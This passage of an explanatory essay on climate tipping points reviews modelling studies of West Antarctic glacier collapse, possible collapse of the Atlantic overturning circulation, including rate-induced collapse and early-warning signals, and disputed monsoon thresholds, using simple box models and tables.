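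The cooling experiments by van den Akker and colleagues are less encouraging. Cutting melting under the shelves to half its present rate delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, even when the cut came after only 50 years. Cutting it to a quarter eventually let the ice regrow, but only if the cut came within the first 200 years. Stopping melting altogether halted the collapse at any stage. Melting in this model varies with the square of the difference between the water's temperature and its freezing point, so cutting melting to a quarter means halving that difference. By their figures, this would require cooling the water near the grounding line by up to 2°C.

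In these runs, a complete stop to melting halts the retreat even late in the collapse, which is evidence that the retreat is not purely self-sustaining. A large new ice shelf forms as the glaciers withdraw, and the retreat continues only if warm water keeps melting that shelf. Van den Akker and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as at least partly driven by the ocean. This distinction makes little difference to people living on coasts if the ocean stays warm.

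Nobody knows how much the water has warmed, so it is unclear whether a return to pre-industrial conditions would cool it enough. Few measurements of the Southern Ocean exist from before recent decades, and scientists still debate how much of the warm water under the glaciers is due to climate change and how much to natural variation. If much of the present melting is natural, it could fade on its own, or it could persist even after people had reversed all the warming they caused.

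The Amundsen Sea, into which both glaciers flow, seems likely to warm in the near future on any likely path of emissions. In a 2023 study using a regional ocean model, Kaitlin Naughten, Paul Holland and Jan De Rydt found that the water would probably warm this century at about three times its historical rate. Melting under the ice shelves did not differ significantly between mid-range emissions and the most ambitious Paris target after they allowed for natural variation. Simulations that hold the ocean at its present temperature may therefore be too optimistic. But the result covers only melting before 2100, and the fate of the glaciers depends on ocean temperatures over several centuries, which later emissions can still affect.

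### Ice cliffs that break under their own weight

Some glaciologists propose a second process, marine ice cliff instability, which works through fracture rather than flow and could be much faster than marine ice sheet instability. If an ice shelf disintegrates, the glacier behind it may end in a bare cliff, which collapses if it is too tall for the ice to support. If the bed deepens inland, the next cliff is taller and collapses too. Estimates often put the critical height at around 100 metres above the water. Since about a tenth of the ice at a grounding line stands above sea level, a cliff of that height requires ice about a kilometre thick.

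Robert DeConto and David Pollard included this process in an ice-sheet model in 2016 and used settings that reproduced estimates of high sea levels in past warm periods. In their model, Antarctica added more than a metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500 under unabated emissions. The IPCC projected in 2021 that Antarctica would add 0.03 to 0.34 metres by 2100.

Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues challenged the cliff hypothesis in 2024. They added a rule for cliff collapse, based on the physics of ice fracture, to three models and removed the floating ice in the Amundsen Sea. In the simulations, Thwaites did not retreat further this century. They then forced its grounding line back into the deeper basin to expose a taller cliff. The ice behind the cliff sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff and slowed its collapse.

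This is good evidence against a runaway collapse of Thwaites within decades, since DeConto and Pollard's projection rested on one model and a much simpler rule. It doesn't rule out cliff collapse after 2100 or in other parts of Antarctica. Even without cliff collapse, Thwaites eventually collapses under the present climate in simulations by Reese's and van den Akker's groups.

### The four questions for West Antarctica

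Carbon dioxide adds harm less evenly here than in Greenland. If Naughten and her co-authors are right, moderate differences in emissions will hardly affect melting under the ice shelves this century. Over longer periods, each tonne still adds to the warming the glaciers face and so raises the chance that their retreat will become irreversible. But if the present climate is already enough to cause a collapse, past emissions and natural variation have made much of the harm unavoidable without lasting cooling.

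In van den Akker and colleagues' model, the deciding event is when the grounding line of Thwaites passes the last prominent ridge, which satellites could observe. This happens about five centuries into the run, long after the emissions that contributed to it, and by then even strong cooling mostly postpones the collapse. No government could identify a single year's emissions as the cause.

Estimates of the temperature limit give little warning either. Bdolach and colleagues cite a range of 1.0°C to 3.0°C, and Global Tipping Points puts the limit at around 1.5°C, with the ice sheet at risk since at least 1°C. Julius Garbe and colleagues found in 2020 that retreat could begin at 1°C to 2°C. Warming of 1.37°C falls inside all of these ranges, so the world may have crossed the limit already. Nobody would be able to tell, because for the first few centuries a committed collapse would look much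 like the retreat that satellites measure today. Reese and colleagues' method assumes that the ice sheet was near balance in 1850, so it also cannot detect a tipping point crossed because of earlier changes in climate.

Reversing a completed collapse would be far harder than preventing one. Garbe and colleagues found that the grounding lines returned to their present positions only when the world was at least 1°C colder than before industrialisation. From today's 1.37°C of warming, the world would have to cool by about 2.4°C. At the IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions, that would mean removing about 5,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than twice what people emitted between 1850 and 2019. As in Greenland, the ice responds slowly enough to allow a temporary overshoot, which the runs by Reese and colleagues suggest could last 300 years. But the water under the shelves has to cool within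 that time, and cooler air alone would not be enough.

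## The Atlantic overturning circulation: a collapse that may depend on the speed of warming

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the ocean's surface. The water cools on the way, sinks in the far north and flows back south at depth. At 26°N the circulation moves about 17 million cubic metres per second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv). The heat it carries keeps northern Europe mild. Carbon Brief's *Ocean current ‘collapse’ could trigger ‘profound cooling’ in northern Europe* describes simulations of a collapse under intermediate emissions, in which London falls to nearly −20°C in one winter in ten and winter extremes in Oslo reach around −48°C.

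Climate models consistently project that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but oceanographers dispute whether it could collapse. Ice sheet loss depends mostly on how warm the planet stays and for how long, but an AMOC collapse may also depend on how fast the planet warms. In some recent simulations, the AMOC survives 5.5°C of slow warming but begins to collapse at 2°C when the warming is fast.

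### How a weaker current weakens itself

Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice makes the surface of the North Atlantic lighter, so it sinks less readily. The AMOC offsets this by bringing salt from the subtropics. If the current slows, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, and the current slows further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback. A slower current also brings less heat, so the northern water cools and becomes denser, which resists further slowing.

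Henry Stommel, an American oceanographer, showed in 1961 that the salt feedback can give the circulation a limit. His model has two boxes of water, a warm one in the south and a cold one in the north, with a current between them:

q = k(a − bS)

qS = F

Here q is the flow and S is how much saltier the southern box is than the northern one. The cold makes the northern water denser by an amount a, b converts the difference in salt into a difference in density, and k relates density to flow. F is the fresh water that enters the north, measured by the salt needed to offset it. In a steady state, the current must bring exactly that much salt. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

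k(aS − bS²) = F

As S rises from zero, each litre of water brings more extra salt, but the current slows. The left-hand side therefore reaches a maximum, at S = a/(2b), where it equals ka²/(4b). If F is larger than this, no northward flow can bring enough salt, and the flowing state disappears. At the limit the flow is k(a − a/2) = ka/2, half of the ka it would be with no fresh water. For smaller inputs, solving for q gives:

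q = (ka/2) × (1 + √(1 − F/F_max)), where F_max = ka²/(4b)

| Fresh water, as a share of the limit | Flow, as a share of its unperturbed value | Recovery rate after a small disturbance, as a share of its unperturbed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Beyond the limit, the flow in the model reverses and settles at about a fifth of its original strength. A reversed current also exchanges water between the boxes, so the second equation then uses the absolute value of q. The reversed flow persists until F falls to zero, which is a strong form of hysteresis.

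Warming reduces a, the density advantage that cold gives the northern water, because the far north warms faster than the tropics. The limit is proportional to a², so a 10% fall in a lowers the limit by 19%, even if no more fresh water arrives. Stommel's model holds a fixed while the current changes, so it leaves out the northern cooling that would slow the current's weakening.

Carbon Brief notes that researchers have since found two stable states in climate models of increasing complexity. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) reported the first such collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a full climate model. They slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic until the current collapsed at about 0.5 Sv, some 65 times Greenland's current melt rate. However, the model has persistent errors that probably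 make its AMOC too stable, so the real limit may be lower.

### The same warming at three speeds

Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, used this model to test whether the speed of warming matters. Throughout their runs they added 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic, about nine-tenths of what causes a collapse by itself. They regard this as a correction for the model's excessive stability. They then raised carbon dioxide from 285 parts per million (ppm) to about 1,160 ppm, four times the pre-industrial level, at three constant speeds:

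| Rise in carbon dioxide per year | Length of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | AMOC remains stable, with warming of 5.5°C at the end |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapse begins at 2.02°C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | Collapse begins at 1.99°C |

Carbon dioxide rose by 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025, so the middle run is close to the present pace.

Surface water in the north can feed the deep current only if it becomes dense enough to sink that far. In the slow run, the surface and the deep ocean grew lighter at the same rate, so surface water could still sink. More evaporation made the Atlantic saltier. Sea ice retreated, so less of it melted in the sinking region and the open water lost heat more easily. Around year 800, the circulation strengthened by 3 Sv after the Labrador Sea had lost much of its ice and water had begun to sink there.

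In the faster runs, the surface water became lighter before the deep ocean could adjust. The sinking nearly stopped, fresh water accumulated near the surface, and the salt-advection feedback became dominant. About a century later, the flow fell below 5 Sv. Henk Dijkstra, one of the study's three authors, says that under faster warming the ocean "simply can't keep up" in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*.

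A simpler model with five boxes shows how speed alone can decide the outcome. When the air over the northern Atlantic warms by 5°C, the limit on fresh water in this model falls from 0.486 Sv to 0.342 Sv. With a constant input of 0.45 Sv, the circulation would collapse however slowly the air warmed. But van Westen and colleagues also let the input fall by 0.04 Sv for each degree that the northern ocean warms, to imitate the greater evaporation and reduced ice melt of the full model. The input then drops below the new limit once the water has warmed by 2.7°C:

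(0.45 − 0.342) ÷ 0.04 = 2.7

If the air warms by 0.01°C a year, the ocean warms enough in time for the circulation to survive. At 0.05°C a year, the limit falls below the input while the water is still too cool, and the circulation collapses. Unlike the textbook example of rate-induced tipping, the five-box model does have a limit, but it moves as the climate warms, and slow warming keeps the input below it.

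Van Westen and colleagues write "AMOC collapse" rather than "tipping point" for their full-model runs because they cannot tell whether warming removes the strong state or whether the weak state would last. In two emissions scenarios extended to 2500, the AMOC was still collapsed at the end but might have recovered later. They do call the collapse rate-induced, because the strong state survived at much higher temperatures in the slow run.

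The result is good evidence that a single temperature limit can mislead, and it agrees with a 1997 study by Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner, which found the same dependence on speed in a much simpler model. It is weaker evidence about the critical speed itself, which three runs place only somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year. The outcome also depends heavily on how much fresh water is added to the model. In a mid-range emissions scenario, the AMOC collapsed with 0.45 Sv added but recovered with 0.18 Sv. With the larger amount, the model's current starts at only about 13 Sv, well below the 17 Sv measured today.

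Van Westen and colleagues also suggest a critical warming rate of 0.29°C per decade, barely above the 0.27°C that Forster and colleagues measured. They calculate it by assuming that a collapse begins at 2.5°C in 2060 and dividing the remaining warming by the remaining time. Because this is an average along one projected path, it does not establish that slightly slower warming would be safe. To match the slow run, the world would have to cut emissions by about four-fifths, assuming that land and ocean kept absorbing the same share.

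### Weakening without a jump

In 2021 the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. None of the newest climate models showed such a collapse. Mehling and Dijkstra (2026), in *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater*, explain that the panel had only medium confidence because the models may be too stable and because they leave out much of Greenland's meltwater. Researchers have since worked on both problems, with conflicting results.

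*Observational constraints project a ~50% AMOC weakening by the end of this century* (Portmann, Swingedouw and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the models' errors by adjusting their projections with observed temperature and salinity at the Atlantic's surface. It estimates that by 2100 the AMOC will be 51% weaker than in 1850–1900, with a range of 43% to 59%. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* puts this decline at 60% more than earlier models predicted. Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist in Potsdam, told the outlet that a current this weak would very likely be on its way to a shutdown. Laura Jackson of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, said it was an open question which projections are most likely.

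A decline of 51% does not by itself show that the AMOC has reached its limit, so the half-strength threshold in Stommel's model does not necessarily support Rahmstorf. In that model, the flowing state ends at exactly half of the flow that would occur without fresh water in the same climate. Warming reduces this reference flow as well, because it reduces a.

Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2025), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, simulated an even larger but gradual decline. They ran EC-Earth3, a European climate model, to 2300 under a very high emissions scenario, with and without a high estimate of Greenland's meltwater. By the end, the flow had fallen to 7.5 Sv without the meltwater and to about 3.5 Sv with it. The second figure is close to what many definitions count as a collapse. But in the runs with meltwater, the AMOC weakened almost linearly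 with the total carbon dioxide emitted until emissions reached zero in 2250, so in this model it behaves like a stock hazard.

Mehling and Dijkstra confirmed that Greenland's meltwater made little difference to the AMOC before 2100. They used an ocean model with a grid of about 10 kilometres, fine enough to capture eddies, the swirling currents that coarser models miss. Under very high emissions, the AMOC had weakened by 9.7 Sv by the last decade of the century, and meltwater weakened it by only another 0.6 Sv. In a coarser version of the model, the same meltwater had more than five times as much effect in a 20th-century climate as in a warming one. Warming had already stopped surface water from sinking as deep, so little of the meltwater reached the deep current. Experiments that add fresh water to an unchanged climate may therefore exaggerate the effect of Greenland's melting. The ocean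 model has limits too, since its runs stop in 2100 and its currents cannot alter the atmosphere.

Longer simulations give more worrying results. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues reported in 2025 that the deep circulation vanished in every model run to 2300 under the highest emissions scenario. It also collapsed in at least one model under each of the lower scenarios. The usual concern is that models are too stable, but Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, ask whether they have become too unstable. They point out that measurements show no clear downward trend in the AMOC. Some of the models also warm too much in response to carbon dioxide, or react too strongly when the air becomes cleaner.

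Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse. Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the AMOC kept flowing in 34 models, even under extreme forcing. Revkin (2025), in *More New Science Undercuts the Hot and Chilly Narrative*, quotes Baker's explanation that strong winds over the Southern Ocean keep it going. A reply on RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, objected that the models were the same as before and behaved the same way. Baker's group used the label "no collapse" for what earlier studies had labelled a collapse. A remnant flow of a few sverdrups fits either description, but it would carry far less heat north than today's current.

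### Is a collapse already unavoidable?

A collapse after 2100 could become unavoidable much earlier. In a preprint posted in June 2026, Phil Holden and colleagues estimated the chance that such a collapse is already unavoidable. The preprint had not passed peer review when Thorsson (2026) described it in July in *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*.

In the simulations, whose results Simms (2026) reports in *New Scientist*, emissions peaked at different dates between 2005 and 2135 and then fell to net zero over 35 years, while Greenland melted at a constant rate. When emissions peaked in 2025 and Greenland's melting added 54 millimetres to sea level by 2100, the chance of an eventual collapse was 10%. With 274 millimetres, it was 23%. When emissions cuts did not begin until 2100, the chance rose to 80%.

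Collapse came 84 years after the point of commitment on average, and around 2060 at the earliest. Ten more years of unabated emissions after that point shortened the average delay to 57 years. Similarly, a larger excess over the limit makes tipping happen sooner in the fold equation.

The 23% figure depends on about 50% more melting than the highest projection for Greenland by 2100 that Petrini and colleagues cite. The meltwater in Mehling and Dijkstra's simulations adds up to roughly 220 millimetres, and it weakened the AMOC by only 0.6 Sv this century. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their models, although Holden's group ran theirs for 300 years.

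Holden's model divides the world into cells 5° across, whereas many leading models use 1°. Baker told *New Scientist* that the coarser grid makes the model less sensitive than some others, which could affect the estimates of risk. Tim Lenton, one of Holden's co-authors, replied that no one has had the computing power to repeat the exercise at a finer scale, and that recent work suggests a finer model might give higher probabilities. The scenarios also stop at net zero, so they don't test whether people could still prevent a "committed" collapse by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

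Another group used a method for rare events, which repeatedly copies and continues the simulations that come closest to a collapse. Under very high emissions, *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm* finds a collapse exceptionally unlikely this century, but puts the chance at 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200. The model leaves out Greenland's meltwater, so these figures may be too low. They are compatible with a delay like the one Holden's group found, since a collapse in 2150 could become unavoidable several decades earlier.

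### Would the current recover?

Nian, Willeit and colleagues (2026) found that carbon dioxide could determine whether a collapse was permanent. They let a simulated climate settle at different levels of carbon dioxide, then shut down the AMOC with fresh water. *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source*, a summary posted by plawiuk (2026), reports that the current fully recovered once the fresh water stopped if carbon dioxide was at the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, but stayed off at 350 ppm or more. The air now contains nearly 430 ppm.

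Mehling and colleagues found a more hopeful result for a weakened AMOC. When they lowered carbon dioxide from its peak back to the 2015 level, the flow recovered to about 20 Sv, which was stronger than at the start. They also found that in seven of eight other models, the AMOC recovered completely after carbon dioxide rose to four times its pre-industrial level and then came back down. Mehling's group turned off the extra meltwater before the recovery began, which made recovery easier. But Guo, Yang and colleagues also found the weakening reversible in a model where the ice sheet kept melting (*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland Ice Sheet melt*, 2026).

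These findings may not conflict, because Mehling and colleagues started the recovery from a weak current that still flowed, while Nian and colleagues started it after a complete shutdown. Nian's results also don't contradict the slow run by van Westen and colleagues, in which a strong AMOC survived at more than 1,100 ppm. A strong and a collapsed state could both be stable in the same climate, as in the fold equation.

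### Warnings from slower recovery

Near its limit, the current in Stommel's model recovers more slowly from disturbances, as the last column of the first table shows. Nobody can give the Atlantic a push and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. If it recovers slowly, each disturbance lasts into the following years, so successive measurements become more alike and the swings grow larger. For small random disturbances of constant strength and a recovery rate of λ per year:

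correlation between one year and the next = e^(−λ)

variance ∝ 1/λ

If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.95 and the variance grows tenfold. Researchers look for these two changes in climate records and call them early-warning signals.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate when a collapse will happen. In Stommel's model, λ² falls linearly as freshwater input rises. If that input grows steadily, a researcher can estimate λ from past records and extend the line for λ² to find when it reaches zero. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used a more elaborate version of this method in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so they inferred its strength from sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870. They forecast a collapse around the middle of this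 century, with a 95% confidence range of 2025 to 2095.

That range covers statistical error only if the method's assumptions are right, and several are doubtful. Temperatures south of Greenland also respond to winds, clouds and air pollution. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 to discuss the AMOC's future disagreed deeply about whether these temperatures reliably show what the current is doing. The forecast also assumes that the AMOC is approaching a fold and that the forcing pushes it there at a steady pace.

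Recovery can slow even when no collapse is approaching. In Stommel's model, if no fresh water enters the north but warming halves a, the flow and the recovery rate both halve, even though the current is nowhere near its limit. *Slowed Response of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation Not a Robust Signal of Collapse*, by McNamara and co-authors, gives a similar warning in its title.

A rate-induced collapse creates the opposite problem, because it may give no such signal. In the example by Ashwin and colleagues, the forcing rises at speed r, the critical speed is μ, and the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r). The recovery rate stays constant as long as r does, so there is no trend to extrapolate. If r then rises above μ, earlier records would have contained little evidence of the danger.

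The experts at the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose" for real-world use, partly because false alarms are a serious concern. Some hoped to combine these warnings with a better physical understanding of the ocean. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) argues more narrowly that signs of lost stability cannot reliably give the probability of a collapse within a set period.

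Physical measurements may be more useful. In their 2024 study, van Westen and colleagues proposed monitoring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. According to their 2026 study, this signal applies only when the ocean is close to equilibrium, which it is not during rapid warming. They instead recommend tracking whether the exchange of heat and fresh water with the air makes the northern surface water denser or lighter. In climate models, a collapse begins when this effect switches from denser to lighter, at around 2.5°C of warming. Detecting the switch could give decades of notice before the worst effects, but the collapse would already have begun.

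### The four questions for the Atlantic circulation

Each tonne of carbon dioxide probably weakens the AMOC slightly, and each raises the chance of a collapse. The timing of emissions may matter much more for the AMOC than for Greenland's ice. If van Westen and colleagues are right, the same total is more dangerous to the AMOC when people emit it over one century than over five, and a carbon budget would not account for this part of the risk.

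Even after a collapse, it would be hard to identify the act that tipped the circulation. Anastasia Romanou and colleagues found in 2023 that the AMOC collapsed in two of ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same mid-range emissions. The runs differed only in natural variability, so chance determined which ones collapsed. If Holden's group is right about the delay, the collapse would also come several decades after the emissions that made it unavoidable.

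Nobody yet knows where the limit is, and scientists disagree about whether realistic emissions could reach one. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate it at 4°C of warming, with a range of 1.4°C to 8°C. Warming of 1.37°C is just below that range, but this offers little reassurance if the limit depends on how fast the planet warms. Paul Voosen writes in *Science*, in an article quoted by Revkin, that most climate researchers consider the AMOC more resilient than the worst cases suggest. Iceland's government nevertheless designated a possible shutdown a national security threat in November 2025.

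People could probably reverse a partial weakening over decades or centuries by lowering carbon dioxide. A complete shutdown could be far harder to undo. In Nian and colleagues' model, carbon dioxide would have to fall below 350 ppm for the current to restart. From today's level, that means removing at least 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about 14 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. The total would be larger because the land and ocean would release some of the carbon they had absorbed.

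## Monsoons: a threshold whose existence is disputed

Monsoons are seasonal winds that carry moist ocean air over land and bring heavy summer rain to South Asia, East Asia, West Africa and other regions. India receives about 80% of its yearly rain between June and September. Scientists disagree about whether monsoons have a tipping point at all, whereas the debate about Greenland is mainly over where its tipping point lies. If monsoons do have one, air pollution is more likely than carbon dioxide to push them past it. Most pollution particles leave the air within weeks, so the danger would depend almost entirely on current emissions rather than those from earlier years.

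### How rain draws in more rain

In summer, land warms faster than the sea. Warm air rises over the land, and moist air flows in from the ocean to replace it. As this air rises, its water vapour condenses into rain and releases latent heat, the energy the water absorbed when it evaporated. The heat warms the air over land further, which strengthens the wind and brings in more moisture. Levermann, Schewe and colleagues call this the moisture-advection feedback (advection is transport by the wind) in *Basic mechanism for abrupt monsoon transitions* (2009).

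Two processes work against the feedback. The wind brings in cooler air from the sea, and the air over land loses heat to space. Levermann and colleagues' model balances these losses against the heat from rain, averaged over a rainy season. In simplified units:

l × w/(1 + w) − w² − c = 0

Here w is the strength of the wind from the sea, l is proportional to the humidity of the ocean air, and c is the heat lost by radiation. The first term, the heat released by rain, levels off in strong winds because the air over land cannot become moister than the ocean air that supplies it. The second term, the heat the wind carries away, contains a square because a stronger wind also goes with a larger temperature difference between land and sea.

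A weak wind brings too little moisture to make up for the radiative loss, so the monsoon needs a minimum humidity. Rearranging the equation gives l = w² + w + c + c/w. If c is 3, the lowest value of l is 8, at w = 1. The table starts from l = 16 and lowers the humidity. The numbers are illustrative.

| Humidity over the ocean, as a share of its starting value | Wind, w | Rainfall, as a share of its starting value |
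|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 100% |
| 75% | 2.32 | 70% |
| 60% | 1.77 | 51% |
| 55% | 1.52 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 33% |
| Below 50% | none | no sustained monsoon |

Levermann and colleagues expressed this limit as the largest radiative loss a monsoon can withstand. Schewe, Levermann and Cheng (2012), in *A critical humidity threshold for monsoon transitions*, restated it as a minimum humidity over the neighbouring ocean. A colder sea surface, for example, could reduce evaporation enough to lower humidity below that minimum.

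The 2009 study also estimated how close real monsoons are to the limit, using weather data from 1948 to 2007. Radiation stayed clear of the limit in West Africa, China and the Bay of Bengal. In India, North America and Australia, the range of radiation overlapped with the estimated range of the limit. These estimates are too rough to show that India is near a tipping point, because they imply that its monsoon was at risk of failing in some of those years, yet it arrived in all of them. Evaporation from land, which the simplest version of the model leaves out, moves the limit further away.

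### The cooling that the theory left out

Levermann and colleagues' equations have no separate term for adiabatic cooling, the cooling of air as it rises and expands. In *Near-linear response of mean monsoon strength to a broad range of radiative forcings*, Boos and Storelvmo (2016) call this omission a fundamental error and argue that it creates the tipping point.

Adding a cooling term to the simplified equation shows why it matters. Stronger winds make more air rise, so the cooling can be written as s × w:

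l × w/(1 + w) − s × w − w² − c = 0

In a weak wind, rain releases heat at a rate of about l × w. If s is smaller than l, some of that heat is left over to offset the radiative loss, and the tipping point remains. If s is at least l, none is left over. The monsoon then needs a net supply of energy from sunlight and the warm, moist ground, and it strengthens smoothly from zero as that supply grows.

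Boos and Storelvmo found the same contrast in a more detailed theoretical model. With adiabatic cooling, rainfall rose without a jump once the net energy supply became positive. When they set the cooling to zero, the monsoon persisted even with a net energy loss but stopped abruptly when the loss exceeded 61.3 watts per square metre.

Levermann, Petoukhov and colleagues (2016) reply in *Abrupt monsoon transitions as seen in paleo-records can be explained by moisture-advection feedback* that the threshold disappears only if the cooling uses up practically all the latent heat. They reject that assumption because the circulation over land depends mainly on latent heat. They also say that their original equations already allow for the cooling implicitly.

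But latent heat can be the largest source of warming and still go mostly towards offsetting the cooling of rising air. A better test is whether a monsoon region takes in or gives off energy overall. Boos and Storelvmo cite observational estimates that summer monsoon regions give off more than they take in, as their theory predicts. This counts against the 2009 model but does not explain the abrupt monsoon changes in records of past climates, which the reply also cites.

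Boos and Storelvmo then tested the idea in the Community Earth System Model. They varied carbon dioxide, sulphate pollution and soot separately, from a quarter to 16 times present levels. In other runs, they varied the share of sunlight that India's land surface reflects from 0% to 100%. An earlier theoretical model had predicted that the monsoon would shut down if the region reflected half the incoming sunlight. In the simulations, rainfall decreased almost linearly as the surface became more reflective, with no jump and no sign of hysteresis.

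This is strong evidence against a nearby tipping point in South Asia's average summer rainfall, because the changes in reflectivity exceed anything that people could plausibly cause. But the result comes from one climate model, and the runs could not test slow changes in ice sheets or vegetation.

### A monsoon that switches every year

Monsoon rain starts abruptly each summer, even though sunlight increases gradually. Katzenberger and Levermann (2025), in *Monsoon hysteresis reveals atmospheric memory*, attribute this to water vapour building up in the air. In spring the air is dry, and rain starts only once there is enough vapour. In autumn the air is still moist, so rain continues under sunlight that was too weak to start it in spring. Katzenberger and Levermann found this pattern in observations from several monsoon regions, then looked for its cause in a simulation.

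*Monsoon Planet* (Katzenberger, Petri and colleagues, 2024) uses an atmospheric model of an ocean-covered planet with a single ring of land around it. The standard set-up has grassland on the ring, no aerosols and 280 ppm of carbon dioxide. A still layer of water 50 metres deep stands in for the ocean. The difference between spring and autumn grew as this layer became shallower, which suggests that the atmosphere causes the delay. If the ocean were causing it, a shallower layer should have shortened the delay, because it stores less heat.

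In another run, Katzenberger and colleagues cut the sunlight on 1 August to its lowest level for the region. Rain continued for about 19 days, until the air above each square metre held less than 35 kilograms of water vapour, equivalent to a layer of water 35 millimetres deep. The monsoon switches on above this amount and off below it, according to *The atmospheric memory that feeds billions of people* (2025), a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

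A delay of 19 days does not prove that there are two stable states, because stored heat can also delay a response. Better evidence is that a wet and a dry state each lasted for more than 60 years in the model under the same sunlight. The model also simulates the cooling of rising air, so the omission that Boos and Storelvmo criticised cannot explain this result. But the simulated planet has only one ring of land, without the mountains and coastlines that shape real monsoons.

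The two findings are compatible. Boos and Storelvmo's climate model reproduces the abrupt start of South Asia's monsoon, but the model's average rainfall responds smoothly because the forcing changes the length and location of the rainy season. If pollution delays the start by ten days, the season's total rainfall drops by roughly ten days' worth.

A yearly switch could still cause a sudden drop in total yearly rainfall if the forcing became strong enough. Suppose sunlight follows a cosine curve over the year, and the level at which rain stops is below the level at which it starts by a tenth of the yearly range. If the midsummer peak only just reaches the starting level, rain begins at the peak and lasts about 37 days. If the peak is slightly weaker, rain never begins. As the peak weakens, yearly rainfall therefore declines gradually until the season is about 37 days long, then drops to zero.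 The observed yearly switch does not show how much pollution or warming this would take, or whether any realistic amount would be enough.

Global Tipping Points concluded in 2025 that recent modelling supports tipping dynamics in the Indian monsoon but that the evidence remains limited. The full assessment, University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), shows only one monsoon, the West African, on its map of potential tipping systems. Govindasamy Bala, who co-authored a separate review that year, takes a similar view in Earth Commission's *New study flags tipping risks in ocean circulation* (2025). He considers abrupt change in the West African monsoon possible, with low confidence, and tipping of the Indian, East Asian and South American monsoons uncertain.

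### The end of the green Sahara

West Africa is a special case partly because its monsoon once reached much further north. Until about 5,000 years ago, grassland and lakes covered large parts of the Sahara. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit had given the northern hemisphere more summer sunlight than it receives today, which strengthened the monsoon. As summer sunlight declined over thousands of years, the monsoon retreated and the desert returned.

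Vegetation probably amplified the change. Jule Charney and colleagues proposed in 1975 that the loss of plants exposes brighter ground, which reflects more sunlight. The surface then cools, less air rises and less rain falls, so more plants die. Losing plants also strengthens the effect because they return water to the air and hold down dust. This feedback differs from the one in the 2009 model, so an abrupt end to the green Sahara would not show that Levermann and colleagues are right about India.

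Records differ on how abruptly North Africa's last wet period ended. Peter deMenocal and colleagues reported in 2000 that dust in a seabed core off Mauritania increased sharply about 5,500 years ago. Some records show the drying taking several centuries, about ten times faster than the change in sunlight. But in 2008 Stefan Kröpelin and colleagues found evidence of much more gradual drying in sediments from Lake Yoa in northern Chad. Timothy Shanahan and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the rain had withdrawn from north to south, following the change in sunlight.

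A gradual retreat of the rain belt can look abrupt at one site. If the belt's edge moves 1,000 kilometres south in 3,000 years, and the change from grassland to desert spans 100 kilometres, any one lake dries out in about 300 years. Boos and Storelvmo raise this problem for records of past monsoons in general. A sudden change at one place may mean that the whole monsoon tipped, or only that a sharp boundary moved past that place. Feedbacks from vegetation could also have caused truly abrupt changes in some regions but not others.

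The green Sahara is therefore good evidence that a slow forcing can cause rapid local change, but weak evidence for a single threshold across North Africa. It is also a poor guide to the effect of carbon dioxide, because the orbital changes altered how sunlight was spread across seasons and latitudes. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the lower end of the West African threshold at 2°C of global warming, with low confidence.

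### Why pollution is a different kind of forcing

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. Rain and settling remove most of these particles within weeks. If a particle stays in the air for one week on average, the air holds about a week's emissions, and only about 2% of the particles remain four weeks after emissions stop (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02). Sulphate is therefore a flow hazard, a danger that depends on the current rate of emissions. Halving sulphur dioxide emissions would halve the amount of sulphate in the air within weeks, whereas halving carbon dioxide emissions would only slow its build-up.

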